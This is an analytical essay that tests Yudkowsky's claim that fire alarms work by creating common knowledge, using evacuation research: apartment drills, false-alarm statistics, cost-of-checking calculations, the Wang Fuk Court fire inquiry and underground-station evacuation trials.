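# How people respond to fire alarms, and what that implies for an AI warning signal

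## The claim about fire alarms and how evacuation is measured

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of artificial intelligence, published the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do more or less any mental work a person can. Yudkowsky was answering people who wanted to put off work on the safety of such systems until some event showed that AGI was close. He argued that no event would, because every sign would be open to argument and nobody would be able to act on it without fear of looking foolish. Katja Grace, another AI researcher, has since disputed this. The essay also makes a claim about ordinary fire alarms, and engineers, psychologists and sociologists have studied what people do in fires since the 1950s.

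Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is poor evidence of fire. He could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was a fire, and smoke coming from under a door is a much better sign. Yet people hesitate over the smoke and have "no trouble reacting" to the alarm. If doubt about the fire were holding them back, they should hesitate more over the alarm. Yudkowsky concludes that they are held back by fear of looking panicky in front of others, and that an alarm removes this fear by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and so on, so nobody loses face by walking out. The experimental support comes from a 1968 study in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students on their own responded about 75% of the time, while five out of eight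 groups of three did nothing.

The room in the experiment had smoke but no alarm, so the experiment is evidence only about why people in a group sit still. The essay relies on everyday experience for its other claim, that an alarm gets them moving.

Evidence from fires and drills can test whether people leave promptly when an alarm sounds, whether they leave because of the alarm or because of smoke, a manager shouting, or the sight of colleagues putting on their coats, and whether those who delay do so out of embarrassment. The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. An office might empty in two minutes because a supervisor ordered everyone out, which would be little evidence that the alarm itself was effective. Or people might take ten minutes to leave for reasons unrelated to how they look to others.

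### The evacuation timeline

Fire engineers divide an evacuation into stages. A fire starts (ignition), and some time later a smoke detector or a person detects it (detection). A bell, siren or recorded voice then alerts the occupants (warning), either at once or after staff have gone to look. The pre-evacuation time runs from a person's first cue until that person starts moving towards an exit. A cue is anything that suggests something may be wrong, such as the alarm, smoke, an odd noise or other people's behaviour, so for someone who smells smoke early, this time starts before the alarm sounds. The last stage is movement, the walk to a place of safety.

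Some studies call the pre-evacuation time pre-movement time or delay, and studies differ on when it ends. Kuligowski and Hoskins (2010), in *Occupant Behavior in a High-rise Office Building Fire*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ended it when a person entered the stairs, a lift or the corridor to the way out. Bonny, Hussain and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated fire video collection for advancing understanding of human behavior*, end it when a person starts some protective action. A small difference between two buildings may come only from these different definitions.

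Whether a design is safe depends on a comparison of two totals. The available safe egress time runs from ignition until conditions become too dangerous for people to escape. The required safe egress time is the time people need to get out, also counted from ignition:

required time = detection + warning + pre-evacuation + movement

The design passes if the required time is shorter than the available time, preferably by a comfortable margin. Pre-evacuation time is the difficult term in this calculation. Kuligowski and Hoskins note that some calculations set it to zero, which assumes that everyone starts to leave as soon as the alarm sounds.

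A hypothetical office floor becomes deadly eight minutes after ignition. The detector takes one minute to pick up the smoke, the alarm sounds half a minute later, and walking out takes three minutes. The table shows the total evacuation time if people take five minutes to start moving, and the total if they also walk twice as fast.

| Minutes | No delay | Five-minute delay | Five-minute delay, double walking speed |
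|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Warning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pre-evacuation | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Movement | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Required time | 4.5 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Available time | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Margin | +3.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 |

With no delay, the floor is empty three and a half minutes before conditions become deadly, so any longer delay leaves people inside too long. A five-minute delay leaves them there for a minute and a half after that point, even though the exits, the detector and the fire are the same. Doubling everyone's walking speed would then get the last person out just as conditions become deadly. *A Review of International Research Efforts Related to Occupant Pre-movement Behaviour* (Whiting, 2005), written for the New Zealand building research body BRANZ, cites a sensitivity analysis with the same result. Walking speed had little effect on whether an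 evacuation succeeded compared with how soon conditions became deadly, how long people took to respond and how soon the fire was detected.

The invented five-minute delay makes up five of the eight minutes between the alarm and safety in the example. This is close to the rule of thumb in *Evaluating the Human Factor on the Fireground*, a trade magazine article from Fire Engineering, that about two-thirds of evacuation time is spent preparing to move. The research literature is less precise but broadly agrees. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* (Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2015) cites studies in which the pre-evacuation period lasted at least as long as the movement. The example also treats a whole floor of people as one person. In a real building, delays vary, and the design has to work for the slowest person, whose delay may be several times the average.

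### From cue to action

Kuligowski (2009), in *The Process of Human Behavior in Fires*, a NIST review of research on building fires and community disasters, argues that people perceive a cue, interpret it, decide what to do and then do it, rather than leaving as an automatic response to an alarm. They can stall at any of these steps, which delays their leaving.

A person first has to notice the warning. Sleep, hearing loss and long hours in the same surroundings make this less likely. Kuligowski also lists the presence of other people as a factor that reduces the chance of noticing.

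Then the person has to interpret the cue. The bell might mean a fire, a drill, a fault or burnt toast. Frequent false alarms and a feeling of being safe in the building make people less likely to conclude that there is a fire. They are more likely to conclude it when several cues agree, when word comes from an official source, or when they see others behaving as if there were a fire. According to Kuligowski, people tend to assume at first that all is well and that they don't need to act. Psychologists call this normalcy bias, and it can reinforce itself. Kinateder and colleagues describe how someone who takes an alarm for a drill may then disregard fainter signs of a real fire.

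The fire researchers add that the assumption is correct most of the time, since most alarms are not fires. Yudkowsky starts from the same fact, but he takes it that people respond readily to a signal that is nearly always false, and looks for a social reason why. The fire researchers treat the alarms' poor record as a reason people respond slowly. Both cannot be right about how people respond, and timing evacuations can do much to show which is.

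People who believe there is a fire must still judge the risk to themselves. A fire on the second floor may seem like little threat to someone on the twentieth. Dense smoke makes people feel more in danger, and so does having family or friends in the building.

Next, people decide what to do, which involves several questions. Researchers first built the Protective Action Decision Model for disasters such as hurricanes and later applied it to fires. As Kinateder and colleagues describe the model, people ask whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves, what they could do, which option is best, and whether they need to act now. A person can conclude that they should leave but still stay to finish an email because they haven't settled the last question.

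Finally, people prepare to leave by fetching coats and bags, saving files, switching off computers and locking doors. In the office fire that Kuligowski and Hoskins studied, respondents reported an average of 1.8 of the five kinds of preparation listed on the questionnaire, and 0.7 of the four kinds of information seeking. Preparing, waiting and helping others were each associated with significantly longer delays.

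The process starts again whenever new information arrives. A person may repeat it several times between hearing the alarm and reaching the stairs, and their second interpretation of the situation tends to be less optimistic than their first.

Whiting describes panic as very rare, if it happens at all. *Gaps in Human Behaviour in Fires Research* (Kinkel, van der Wal and colleagues, 2025) summarises decades of fire studies as showing that people ignore or misread cues, search for information, fight the fire and help others, but do not panic.

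Embarrassment could delay someone who thinks there is probably a fire but doesn't want to be the first to stand up. It cannot explain the delay of someone who never noticed the alarm or sincerely took it for a test. Other people can also influence us without embarrassment. If I see you sitting calmly, I may conclude that there is no fire and stay put for that reason, without thinking about how I would look. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when everyone in the room interprets everyone else's calm this way. Yudkowsky mentions it but emphasizes the fear of looking foolish. The two explanations are hard to distinguish in the smoke-filled room experiment.

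### Milling

Disaster researchers use the term "milling" for looking for more information and talking with others about what is happening before deciding what to do. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), an American review of research on public warnings, lists milling among the things people do between receiving a warning and taking protective action, along with finding the people they are close to and getting ready.

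A false missile alert that authorities in Hawaii sent out in January 2018 suggests that a public alarm is not enough by itself. When researchers later asked residents what they had done, most said they had looked for more information instead of going straight to shelter, according to *Don't panic*, a University of Georgia news report on the study. The alert reached phones across the whole state, so if people had lacked only common knowledge of the danger, they should have moved. The comparison with fire alarms is limited because people had no marked exits to follow, and many may not have known where to go.

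Observers can easily mistake milling for embarrassment, because both involve looking at other people. But someone who asks a colleague whether the alarm is real has already shown concern in public, which a person afraid of seeming foolish would presumably avoid (though asking risks less embarrassment than walking out alone). The two explanations also suggest different remedies, because an embarrassed person needs permission to leave, while a person who is milling needs to know what is happening. Wood and colleagues (2018), in *Milling and Public Warnings*, found that longer warning messages made people less inclined to search for and confirm information than shorter ones did. This fits the milling explanation, although the study measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

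How much milling delays people is less certain than the textbooks suggest. Earlier studies had linked searching for information to longer delays, but in the office fire that Kuligowski and Hoskins analysed, it made no significant difference overall, perhaps because people had already heard some information over the loudspeakers.

### What "ignoring an alarm" can mean

*Why Building Occupants Ignore Fire Alarms* (2000), a technical note by Guylène Proulx of the National Research Council of Canada, presupposes in its title that people ignore alarms. But "ignore" covers several different situations, and only some of them count against Yudkowsky's claim.

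A person may not hear the alarm because it is too faint in a back room, or because they are asleep or deaf. This is a failure of equipment or placement and doesn't show whether alarms persuade people who do hear them.

People may also hear a fire alarm without recognising it. Proulx and Chantal Laroche, an audiologist at the University of Ottawa, tested this in a study that the National Research Council of Canada reported in 2001. They played six warning sounds through headphones to 307 people in shopping centres, offices, libraries and airports. One was the temporal-three pattern, the international standard signal for evacuating a building. Although 71% said they had heard it before, only 6%, or 17 people, identified it as a fire or evacuation alarm. Many thought it was a busy telephone line or an alarm clock. On a ten-point scale, they rated its urgency at 3.97 on average, the lowest of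 the six sounds, which included a truck's reversing beeper. Half recognised an old-fashioned fire bell, and its average urgency rating was 7.17.

The 6% figure is probably too low for a real building, because a clip played through headphones is a weaker hint than a siren in a corridor, and it may well be out of date, because the signal was still fairly new in Canadian buildings at the time. When participants identified a sound as a fire alarm, they generally rated it as significantly more urgent. A noise can produce common knowledge of a fire only if people know what it means. The researchers thought it "unrealistic" to expect even people who recognise the signal to start leaving as soon as it sounds, and they recommended that staff or a voice message always back it up.

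People can also ignore a fire alarm because they don't believe it. A columnist in the NFPA Journal (2017), the magazine of the US National Fire Protection Association, asked about an alarm at an airport and learned that the porters heard alarms so often that they ignored them unless someone radioed to say that this one was real. In this anecdote, the porters knew what the sound was, and presumably knew that everyone else had heard it too, but they had no reason to believe it. Facilitiesnet's *3 Fire Safety Myths*, an article for building managers, lists such nuisance alarms as one of four common reasons why people disregard the signal, along with not hearing it, not recognising it and not knowing the proper response.

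Some people who seem to ignore an alarm half believe it and are looking for a reason to go or stay, a behavior called milling. An observer timing the evacuation would record them as slow, even though the alarm prompted them to start checking.

Some people also stay because somebody has told them to. In 2008 a fire broke out low down in a 32-storey office building in the United States. As Kuligowski and Hoskins reconstruct it, a recorded voice told the occupants below the fifth floor to leave, and told everyone from the fifth floor up that they were in a safe place and should wait. Within five minutes someone set off a manual alarm on the sixth floor, and the system began telling people on floors five to seven to go down three floors. It again told those on the eighth floor and above to wait. About 15 minutes later a live announcement ordered everybody out.

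People reported an average pre-evacuation time of 10.4 minutes, with answers ranging from 1 to 45. About 65% of the sample were on the eighth floor or higher, where the loudspeakers had told them to stay. The analysis found that a person's floor affected the delay, probably because the messages differed. Much of a long average delay can therefore come from people following instructions rather than ignoring an alarm, so whether such a figure counts against Yudkowsky depends on what the occupants had heard.

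### Drills, experiments and surveys

Drills let researchers time people as they respond to an alarm in a building they know. Unannounced drills are far more informative about hesitation than announced ones, because the occupants don't expect the alarm. Proulx (1994), in *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm*, observed drills in four mid-rise apartment buildings of about 100 apartments each. Because a drill normally has no smoke, it comes closest to testing the effect of the alarm alone. However, nobody is in danger during a drill, and Whiting calls the suitability of such data debatable.

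In experiments, researchers can control the conditions. In *The effects of three environmental factors on building evacuation time*, Kinkel, van der Wal and Hoogendoorn (2024) had 153 participants evacuate a building under different combinations of alarm, darkness and exit signs. Evacuation took over a quarter longer when the alarm sounded in the dark with the exit signs unlit. Bonny and colleagues instead showed people videos of simulated room fires and asked how dangerous they looked. This isolates the judgement of risk, but watching a video is different from being in a smoky corridor.

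Of these sources, only surveys and interviews after fires come from situations where the danger was real, but the times they report are usually the occupants' own estimates. The 2008 office survey collected about 670 questionnaires from a building that held some 4,400 people on a normal day, and the analysis used 375 of those questionnaires. Such surveys also leave out the dead, who in some fires include the people who waited longest.

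## Apartment drills in Canada and the effect of false alarms

In 1994, Proulx described evacuation drills in four mid-rise apartment buildings. Residents had received a memo saying that a drill would take place in the coming week. They included adults, children, old people and people with disabilities, with one to four people living in each flat. Printed instructions in every building told all residents to leave or go to an area of refuge (a protected spot where people can wait for help), so if everyone had complied, 100 to 200 people would have moved in each drill. Local fire departments helped run the drills, and video cameras around the buildings recorded when each person set off.

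After the alarm sounded, people took from 30 seconds to more than 24 minutes to start leaving. Most of those who heard it started after about two and a half minutes.

This result supports Yudkowsky more than the reputation of fire alarms would suggest. People were at home, with no smoke in the air, and most of those who heard the bell left in roughly the time it takes to put on shoes, find the keys and pick up a child. However, the memo must have helped people to recognise the alarm and see that they were supposed to act on it, while also giving them an excellent reason to think there was no fire and no need to hurry. Also, only people who left have a start time, so the two and a half minutes leaves out anyone who stayed in their apartment for the whole drill.

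Embarrassment probably doesn't explain the delay. At home, only family can see how a resident reacts, and in the smoke-filled room experiment, students who were alone acted most readily. A resident might still dread being the only person outside. But getting ready seems enough to explain a delay of two or three minutes, and people who never worry about looking foolish have to get ready too.

### People who did not hear the alarm

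Proulx gives the two-and-a-half-minute figure only for people who heard the alarm. A bell in a corridor has to be audible through a flat's front door and perhaps a bedroom door, and over a television or a shower. So Proulx discusses the alarm system and the position of the bells as influences on delay, alongside training and what people did before leaving. A resident who started to leave after 20 minutes may have hesitated the whole time, or may not have known about the alarm until a neighbour knocked.

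The two cases look the same on a corridor camera. But if the resident's first cue is the neighbour's knock after 19 minutes, and they leave a minute later, the pre-evacuation time is only one minute.

In an invented example, 70 residents hear an alarm and start to leave after two and a half minutes, while 30 don't hear it and start to leave after ten, when someone fetches them. The average delay is 4.75 minutes. A training campaign that halved the delay among those who hear the alarm would reduce the average to about 3.9 minutes. If the bells were moved so that everyone heard them and responded as the 70 did, the average would fall to 2.5 minutes. Someone who saw only the original average could conclude that residents were ignoring the alarm, when many of them couldn't hear it.

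Whiting lists the most common first actions from two older surveys of people who had been in real fires. In an American study from 1977, the top five were telling others, getting dressed, fetching family, leaving the building and entering the building. In a British study from 1972, they were fighting the fire, going to where it was, closing the door on it, setting off the alarm and turning off appliances. Leaving ranks fourth on the American list and doesn't appear on the British one. Many of these people had presumably found the fire themselves, so they could do things that are impossible in a drill, such as fighting the fire. Getting dressed and fetching family are the actions most likely to carry over to an apartment building where a bell is ringing but there is no visible sign of fire.

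Investigating can also use up the time people need to leave. Fire Engineering's *Minimizing Evacuation Response Times in Fires* compares 23 people who went to investigate with 22 who didn't. Five of the investigators evacuated as their first action, compared with 16 of the others. Twelve of the investigators warned other people, compared with two of the others. Of the remaining investigators, two ignored the fire, two fetched wet towels and one went to get identity papers. The groups are small and people chose whether to investigate, so the comparison can't show that investigating made anyone stay. But it suggests that people who investigate help others by warning them, perhaps at greater risk to themselves.

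### Offices, and a fire that killed six

Proulx and Fahy (1997) reviewed five cases in *The Time Delay To Start Evacuation*: drills in mid-rise apartment buildings, high-rise apartment buildings and mid-rise offices, a fire that killed six people in a Canadian high-rise apartment building, and the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. They focused on problems in alerting people, delays, and the reasons for the delays.

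Offices generally start to empty sooner than apartment buildings, and most of the likely reasons have little to do with the alarm. Office workers are awake, dressed and away from their children and pets. Many share a room, so if one person hears the alarm, the others soon know about it. Their employer can also train them and appoint someone to clear the floor. Whiting notes that people in public places tend to take their lead from those around them, partly because the group has no hierarchy. An office does have one, so when a manager tells staff to leave, they no longer have to decide for themselves whether the alarm is serious.

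So a fast office drill shows little about the effect of the bell itself. The same authority can slow people down, as in the 2008 American office fire, where most people were told over the loudspeakers to wait.

The fatal apartment fire belongs in the comparison because a drill leaves out the worst consequence of delay. In a drill, the resident who sets off after 24 minutes walks down an empty staircase. In a real high-rise fire, the way out may get worse while people are getting ready, so someone who leaves late can face much more danger than a neighbour who took the same stairs earlier.

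### How often an alarm means a fire

Proulx's 2000 technical note on why occupants ignore alarms covers both false alarms and the signals themselves. *Evacuation*, in Canadian Consulting Engineer, attributes the problem in large buildings mainly to frequent false alarms, whatever the signal sounds like.

The latest official figures for England, which Fire Risk Assessment Network's *Fire statistics* reproduces, cover the year to June 2026. Fire services attended 26,367 fires in dwellings and 13,111 in other buildings, or 39,478 in all. They also attended 178,003 false alarms "due to apparatus", meaning that alarm equipment went off without a fire. (Another 77,028 false alarms came from people who called in good faith, and 5,546 were malicious. The estimate leaves these out because many were phone calls, with no bell ringing.)

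Turning these counts into a probability requires assumptions, because some burning buildings have no working alarm and people silence many false alarms before anyone calls the fire service. The table shows the results for three sets of guesses.

| Assumption | Fires with an alarm | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every building fire set off an alarm | 39,478 | 178,003 | 18% |
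| Half of building fires did | 19,739 | 178,003 | 10% |
| Half did, and fire services attended only half of the false alarms | 19,739 | 356,006 | 5% |

The last row is probably nearest to what an occupant experiences. It also agrees fairly well with the records of King's College London, one of the few places that count every activation. Chagger and Smith (2014) obtained these records for *The causes of false fire alarms in buildings*. Alarms in the college's 74 buildings went off 235 times in the academic year 2011–12, and the London Fire Brigade attended 113 of those. Six of the 235 were fires, and another 20 were what the college calls near misses, with smoke but no flames, nearly all from cooking. Fires and near misses together made up 11% of activations, and fires alone made up 2.6%. There was one major fire, which was arson.

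The rest had everyday causes. Over three years, people knocked manual call points by accident 27 times and mistook them for door-release buttons 12 times. Burnt toast caused at least 20 activations, and spiders or other bugs nesting in a detector caused five. According to News on the Block's *Over 56,000 emergency callouts for false alarms in purpose-built flats*, purpose-built flats produced about 22% of the 255,047 false alarms that England's fire services attended in the year to March 2026.

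This supports Yudkowsky's premise that an alarm usually doesn't mean a fire, but an alarm is still strong evidence of one. If a building has one fire every 50 years, the chance that a fire starts in any particular ten minutes is about 1 in 2.6 million. If an alarm raises that chance to 1 in 20, it has multiplied it by more than 100,000. Smoke under the door is a better sign because it would raise the chance to near certainty. But staying put after an alarm can be a mistake even for someone who correctly thinks it's probably nothing, because a 5% chance of being in a burning building is enormous compared with everyday risks.

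### Leaving at once or checking first

Whether to leave immediately or check first depends on the consequences of each choice as well as the probability of a fire. Let p be the chance that the alarm means a fire, L the inconvenience of leaving, k the inconvenience of checking, h the extra chance of dying in a real fire because of the time spent checking, and V the value of the rest of one's life. L, k and V can all be measured in minutes. We assume that a check always shows whether there is a fire, and that the exit is safe for those who leave promptly.

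cost of leaving at once = L

cost of checking first = k + p × (L + h × V)

The second line says that the checker always pays for the check, and in a real fire also has to leave, having run an extra risk. Leaving at once is the better choice when

p × h × V > (1 − p) × L − k

The left side is the average amount of life lost to the delay, and the right side is the average time saved by checking first and avoiding pointless trips down the stairs.

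The table shows the value of h above which leaving at once is the better choice, assuming that leaving takes 15 minutes, checking takes two, and the person can expect to live 40 more years, or about 21 million minutes.

| Chance that the alarm means a fire | Leave at once if checking adds more than this risk of death in a fire |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 86,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 183,000 |
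| 90% | leave in any case |

These risks are small, and it's not obvious whether the risk from a two-minute check is above or below them. Fire Risk Assessment Network reports that England had 254 fire deaths and 39,859 fires in dwellings and other buildings in the year to March 2026. Even if all the deaths happened in those buildings, that is one death for every 157 fires. If a typical building with an alarm holds 100 people, each of them faces a risk of about 1 in 15,700 per fire. If a two-minute check accounts for a tenth of that risk, h is about 1 in 157,000.

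At that value, if a building's alarms are right 10% of the time, leaving at once is slightly better than checking first. At 5%, checking first is better, and at 1% it is much better. The exact figures are unreliable because the 100 people and the tenth are guesses. Counting injuries would favour leaving, while a freezing night or three children to dress would favour checking. Still, the exercise shows that the choice can be close, and that a sensible person with no fear of embarrassment could switch from leaving to checking only because the alarms had become less reliable.

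The speed of the fire affects h. On the imaginary office floor described earlier, people who left at once had three and a half minutes to spare, so a two-minute check would have harmed no one, but a five-minute check would have killed some of them. In most fires a short check is harmless, but in a few fast ones it can be fatal, and the person hearing the bell doesn't know which kind of fire it is. If these fast fires raise the share of the risk of death due to a two-minute check from a tenth to a fifth, leaving at once becomes the better choice even at 5%.

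The last row of the table is the most practical. Once people smell smoke or hear a neighbour shouting, a fire is so likely that checking takes more time than it saves. This fits most of the fire research, where people who didn't move after the first cue do so after a second. It also suggests that checks should be very short. Sniffing the air in the corridor takes ten seconds and adds very little risk, whereas searching the building for the source takes minutes.

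Checking is also wasteful if everyone does it. King's College uses a pre-alarm in some buildings, which gives staff time to investigate before the full alarm sounds, and Chagger and Smith credit this with averting 23 full evacuations in 2011–12. One trained person checks on behalf of hundreds of people. When the fire is real, the pre-alarm delays everyone's evacuation, so the arrangement makes sense only if somebody goes to look straight away.

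### Whether false alarms slow people down

If people responded to alarms as the calculation recommends, more false alarms would mean slower evacuations. Most fire-safety writers think false alarms do have this effect. Jelenewicz, in *Fire Alarm Doesn't Guarantee Building Occupants Will Evacuate*, says that nuisance alarms make the whole system less credible. The best-known evidence is anecdotal, such as the story of airport porters who ignored every alarm that didn't come with a radio call. The NFPA Journal columnist who told that story reasonably asked what the alarm was for if staff needed separate notice, and who would make all the calls. The porters were relying on somebody else to check the alarm, as people do at King's College, but it wasn't clear that anyone was responsible for checking.

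Surveys give the idea some support. May's 2016 Auburn University dissertation, *Building Occupant Evacuation Response to Multiple Perceived False Fire Alarms*, surveyed 295 people about their attitudes to evacuating. Nuisance alarms had a statistically significant relationship with those attitudes among people who had never suffered a loss in a fire, whether or not they knew somebody who had. *Behavioural responses to fire alarm in high-rise buildings in Hong Kong* surveyed 327 people. Those who had been through a building fire seemed likely to respond sooner than those who hadn't, some of whom said they would treat an alarm as false or as a test. Both results are compatible with the idea that people learn from the alarms they have experienced, so that someone who has heard only false alarms expects another, and one real fire may outweigh many false alarms.

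But these are answers to questionnaires, and people may not know how they would behave. There are also reasons to doubt that the effect is large. Most of Proulx's residents who heard the bell left within a few minutes, though the memo had practically told them there was no fire. False alarms also give people practice, since they learn what the signal sounds like and where the stairs are. And a building with many false alarms is likely to be badly run, with faint bells and untrained staff, which would slow people down even if they trusted the system completely.

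King's College could have provided a better test. Between 2009–10 and 2012–13, it cut fire alarm activations in its halls of residence from 135 a year to 38, while the number in its academic buildings stayed at 148. If false alarms make people indifferent, evacuations should have become faster in the halls but not in the academic buildings. Chagger and Smith list reduced complacency as a benefit of fewer alarms, but the records of activations and their causes don't include how long people took to get out.

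False alarms probably slow people down, since this is a reasonable way to respond to them and both the surveys and the anecdotes suggest it happens. The size of the effect is unknown. If the effect is real, it is a problem for the view that alarms work by creating common knowledge, because the hundredth false alarm is just as public as the first.

### Alarms that did not sound: Wang Fuk Court

On 26 November 2025, a fire spread through seven of the eight towers of Wang Fuk Court, a subsidised housing estate in Hong Kong's Tai Po district, and killed 168 people. Bamboo scaffolding and mesh surrounded all eight towers for a renovation. It was the city's deadliest fire since 1948 (Wong, 2026, *Claim that fire alarms would not have saved lives in Tai Po*).

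The fire alarm system at Wang Fuk Court was off, and had been for more than six months. Victor Dawes, the senior counsel assisting the official inquiry, told its hearings that the property management company, ISS, had switched off the main power supply to the fire pumps, and that the same switch controlled the entire alarm, according to The Standard's *Oversight failures exposed as fire safety systems found disabled for months*. The estate sent the Fire Services Department a notice that it was suspending fire installations but, The Standard reports, did not mention in it that the alarm was off. King's College also disconnects detectors during building work, since dust sets them off, but it isolates particular zones and sometimes fits heat detectors in place of smoke detectors until the work ends.

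Residents of Wang Fuk Court had to discover the fire for themselves. The Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026) reported the testimony of two people from Wang Cheong House, the first tower to burn. Ko Yee-lui's television lost its signal, and moments later there was a smell of burning. By the time Ko noticed smoke in the flat and opened the door, a white haze filled the corridor. Tse Yuk-wa heard no alarm while trying to escape and had no way to alert all the neighbours. People didn't know there was a fire, and those who did couldn't tell the others fast enough. Nothing in the testimony suggests that they were waiting for permission to leave. An alarm tells everyone about a fire at the same time, so broadcasting a danger has value even if it does nothing about embarrassment.

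Aaron Chan, a lawyer for one of the fire service contractor's directors, argued that a working alarm would not have saved lives. He told the inquiry that people in the first tower would have had less than ten minutes to escape even with a prompt warning. Wong reports that the judge in charge called Chan's remarks "hardly acceptable" and asked whether they were an attempt to evade responsibility.

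*It could send several hundred people to their deaths* (Apps, 2026), a journalist's account of the inquiry's final report, gives a timeline that allows a rough check. A camera picked up faint smoke at 2.33 pm, and another recorded a man shouting at 2.42 that a cigarette had set things alight. A resident phoned the fire service at 2.50. The scaffolding wrap caught fire at about 2.58, and flames reached the roof in less than a minute. Workers had opened makeshift doors from the scaffold into the stairwells, and residents testified that thick black smoke had filled both staircases by 2.58.

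Indoor detectors might not have detected a fire on an outside roof, so this estimate assumes that somebody pressed a working alarm at 2.50. That was eight minutes before the smoke arrived, so the lawyer's ten minutes is about right. If people set off after two and a half minutes, like most of Proulx's residents who heard the bell, and came down one floor every 15 seconds, they could have descended about 22 floors in that time. That would have been enough for perhaps two-thirds of the 32-storey building. People from the top floors would have been on the stairs when the smoke came in, which might have been worse than staying at home. If the man who shouted at 2.42 had pressed an alarm instead, people would have had 16 minutes, enough for everyone who could manage the stairs at that pace and didn't take as long to set off as Proulx's slowest residents.

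The argument about ten minutes also applies only to the first tower. The other six that burned caught fire over about an hour, according to RTHK (2026), so an alarm could have given their residents longer. Not all of them would have needed it, since roughly 90% of the dead were in two towers, Wang Cheong House and Wang Tai House. That figure comes from the testimony of Yiu Men-yeung, a senior fire official, reported in RTHK's *'Various missteps led to high Wang Fuk toll'* (2026). Yiu named disabled alarms as one of several factors, along with blocked exits and flammable polystyrene over the windows. Dawes also listed the alarms that did not work as one of several failures, along with scaffolding nets that were not fire retardant and missing stairwell windows that turned the stairs into a chimney. Dawes told the inquiry that the government's investigators and the inquiry's own experts agreed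 the disaster was entirely avoidable.

Hong Kong's government published the inquiry's report on 29 October 2026. The chief executive, John Lee, apologised and promised criminal proceedings, a ban on bid-rigging in building maintenance, a new bureau to oversee such work and a central data system, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong reveals findings of probe into deadly residential fire* (2026).

Shi (2026), in *Fire commanders admit to evacuation gaps with inactive alarms*, reports that fire commanders arrived without knowing which safety systems were off, and that firefighters testified they had no official guidelines for evacuating people when the alarms fail. The city had a system that can make mobile phones sound a loud, high-pitched alarm. Wong and Ma, in *Hong Kong fire services declined Tai Po alert over confusion fears*, report that the fire services decided against using it because they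 feared it might confuse trapped people. The fire services also told the inquiry that the system could have taken up to an hour to activate, and by then all seven towers were burning.

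## Bells, staff and spoken messages in an underground station

The residents in Proulx's apartment drills had a memo telling them to expect an alarm, and printed instructions for what to do when they heard it. Passengers in an underground station usually have neither. Many don't know the building well, the people around them are strangers, and they are on their way somewhere else. If a loud, public bell is enough to get people moving, it should work there too.

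Proulx had already tested this with Jonathan Sime, a British psychologist who studied how people behave in fires. *To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency: Why Not Tell People The Truth?* (Proulx and Sime, 1991) describes five evacuations of one station on the Tyne and Wear Metro, the light railway that serves Newcastle in north-east England. *Human Response to Emergency Communication* (Omori, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2017) reports that safety managers at the time often withheld information during emergencies because they thought the information would cause panic, and that withholding it can leave people slow to respond and unsure what to do.

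### Five evacuations

The local transport authority commissioned the research to find out how well its communication system would work in an emergency. Proulx and Sime first studied how passengers found their way around the underground stations on ordinary days. They then ran five evacuations of the station with the most complicated layout. According to Sime's *Crowd facilities, management and communications in disasters* (1999), the evacuations followed the scenario of the King's Cross fire, which killed 31 people in a London Underground station in 1987.

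A bell rang every time, but the other information varied. "Minimal" announcements gave no directions, while "directive" ones told people what to do. The table gives times in minutes and seconds. The concourse is the hall at the top of the escalators.

| Warning | Start moving, concourse | Start moving, foot of escalators | Station clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell alone | 8:15 | 9:00 | 14:47 |
| Bell and two staff | 2:15 | 3:00 | 8:00 |
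| Bell and minimal announcements | 1:15 | 7:40 | 10:30 |
| Bell, two staff and directive announcements | 1:15 | 1:30 | 6:45 |
| Bell and improved directive announcements | 1:30 | 1:00 | 5:45 |

When only the bell rang, passengers took more than eight minutes to start moving. Conditions on the imaginary office floor described earlier became deadly eight minutes after ignition, so people who responded this slowly there would not yet have started to leave.

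The station cleared nine minutes sooner with the improved announcements than with the bell alone, and seven and a half of those minutes came from people starting to move earlier. Once people had set off, the station took between about three and six minutes to empty, whatever the warning.

With the minimal announcements, people in the concourse left after little more than a minute, but people at the foot of the escalators waited almost as long as they had with the bell alone. One plausible reason is that someone in the concourse is close to the street and only needs to know that it's time to go. Someone further down also has to decide whether to take the escalator, look for another way out or get on a train, and an announcement without directions doesn't help them choose.

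Two staff members made a large difference even without announcements. Passengers can ask someone in uniform what is going on, so they spend less time milling, and an order from someone who works there is hard to mistake for a test.

### What five evacuations cannot show

Proulx and Sime ran each condition once. The passengers, the size of the crowd and the trains differed between evacuations, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in times came from the warnings. With the same minimal announcements, the delays in two parts of the station were more than six minutes apart, so variation unrelated to the warning can be large. The half-minute or so between the two fastest evacuations therefore means very little. The difference between one minute and eight is harder to attribute to chance, particularly as it appears in both parts of the station when the announcements give directions.

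The order of the evacuations could also have affected the results. If they took place in the order the paper numbers them, the best announcements came last, when the control room had had the most practice and some regular passengers might already have been through an evacuation.

The bell rang in all five trials, so the experiment can't show whether the announcements would have worked without it. It also can't separate the effects of every measure. Adding directive announcements to the bell and staff cut the clearing time from 8:00 to 6:45, but that difference could easily be chance. The most useful comparison is between the minimal and the improved announcements, because neither involved extra staff. Between those two trials, the content of the announcements changed and the delay at the foot of the escalators fell from 7:40 to 1:00.

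This fits poorly with Yudkowsky's explanation. Everyone in the station could hear the bell and could tell that everyone else heard it, so it should have removed the embarrassment of leaving. The people downstairs seem to have needed information more than an excuse to leave. An announcement also gives people permission to go, but if permission was what they had been waiting for, the minimal announcements should have worked too. Those were just as public and came from the same authority, yet they had little effect on the people downstairs.

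### What people think a bell means

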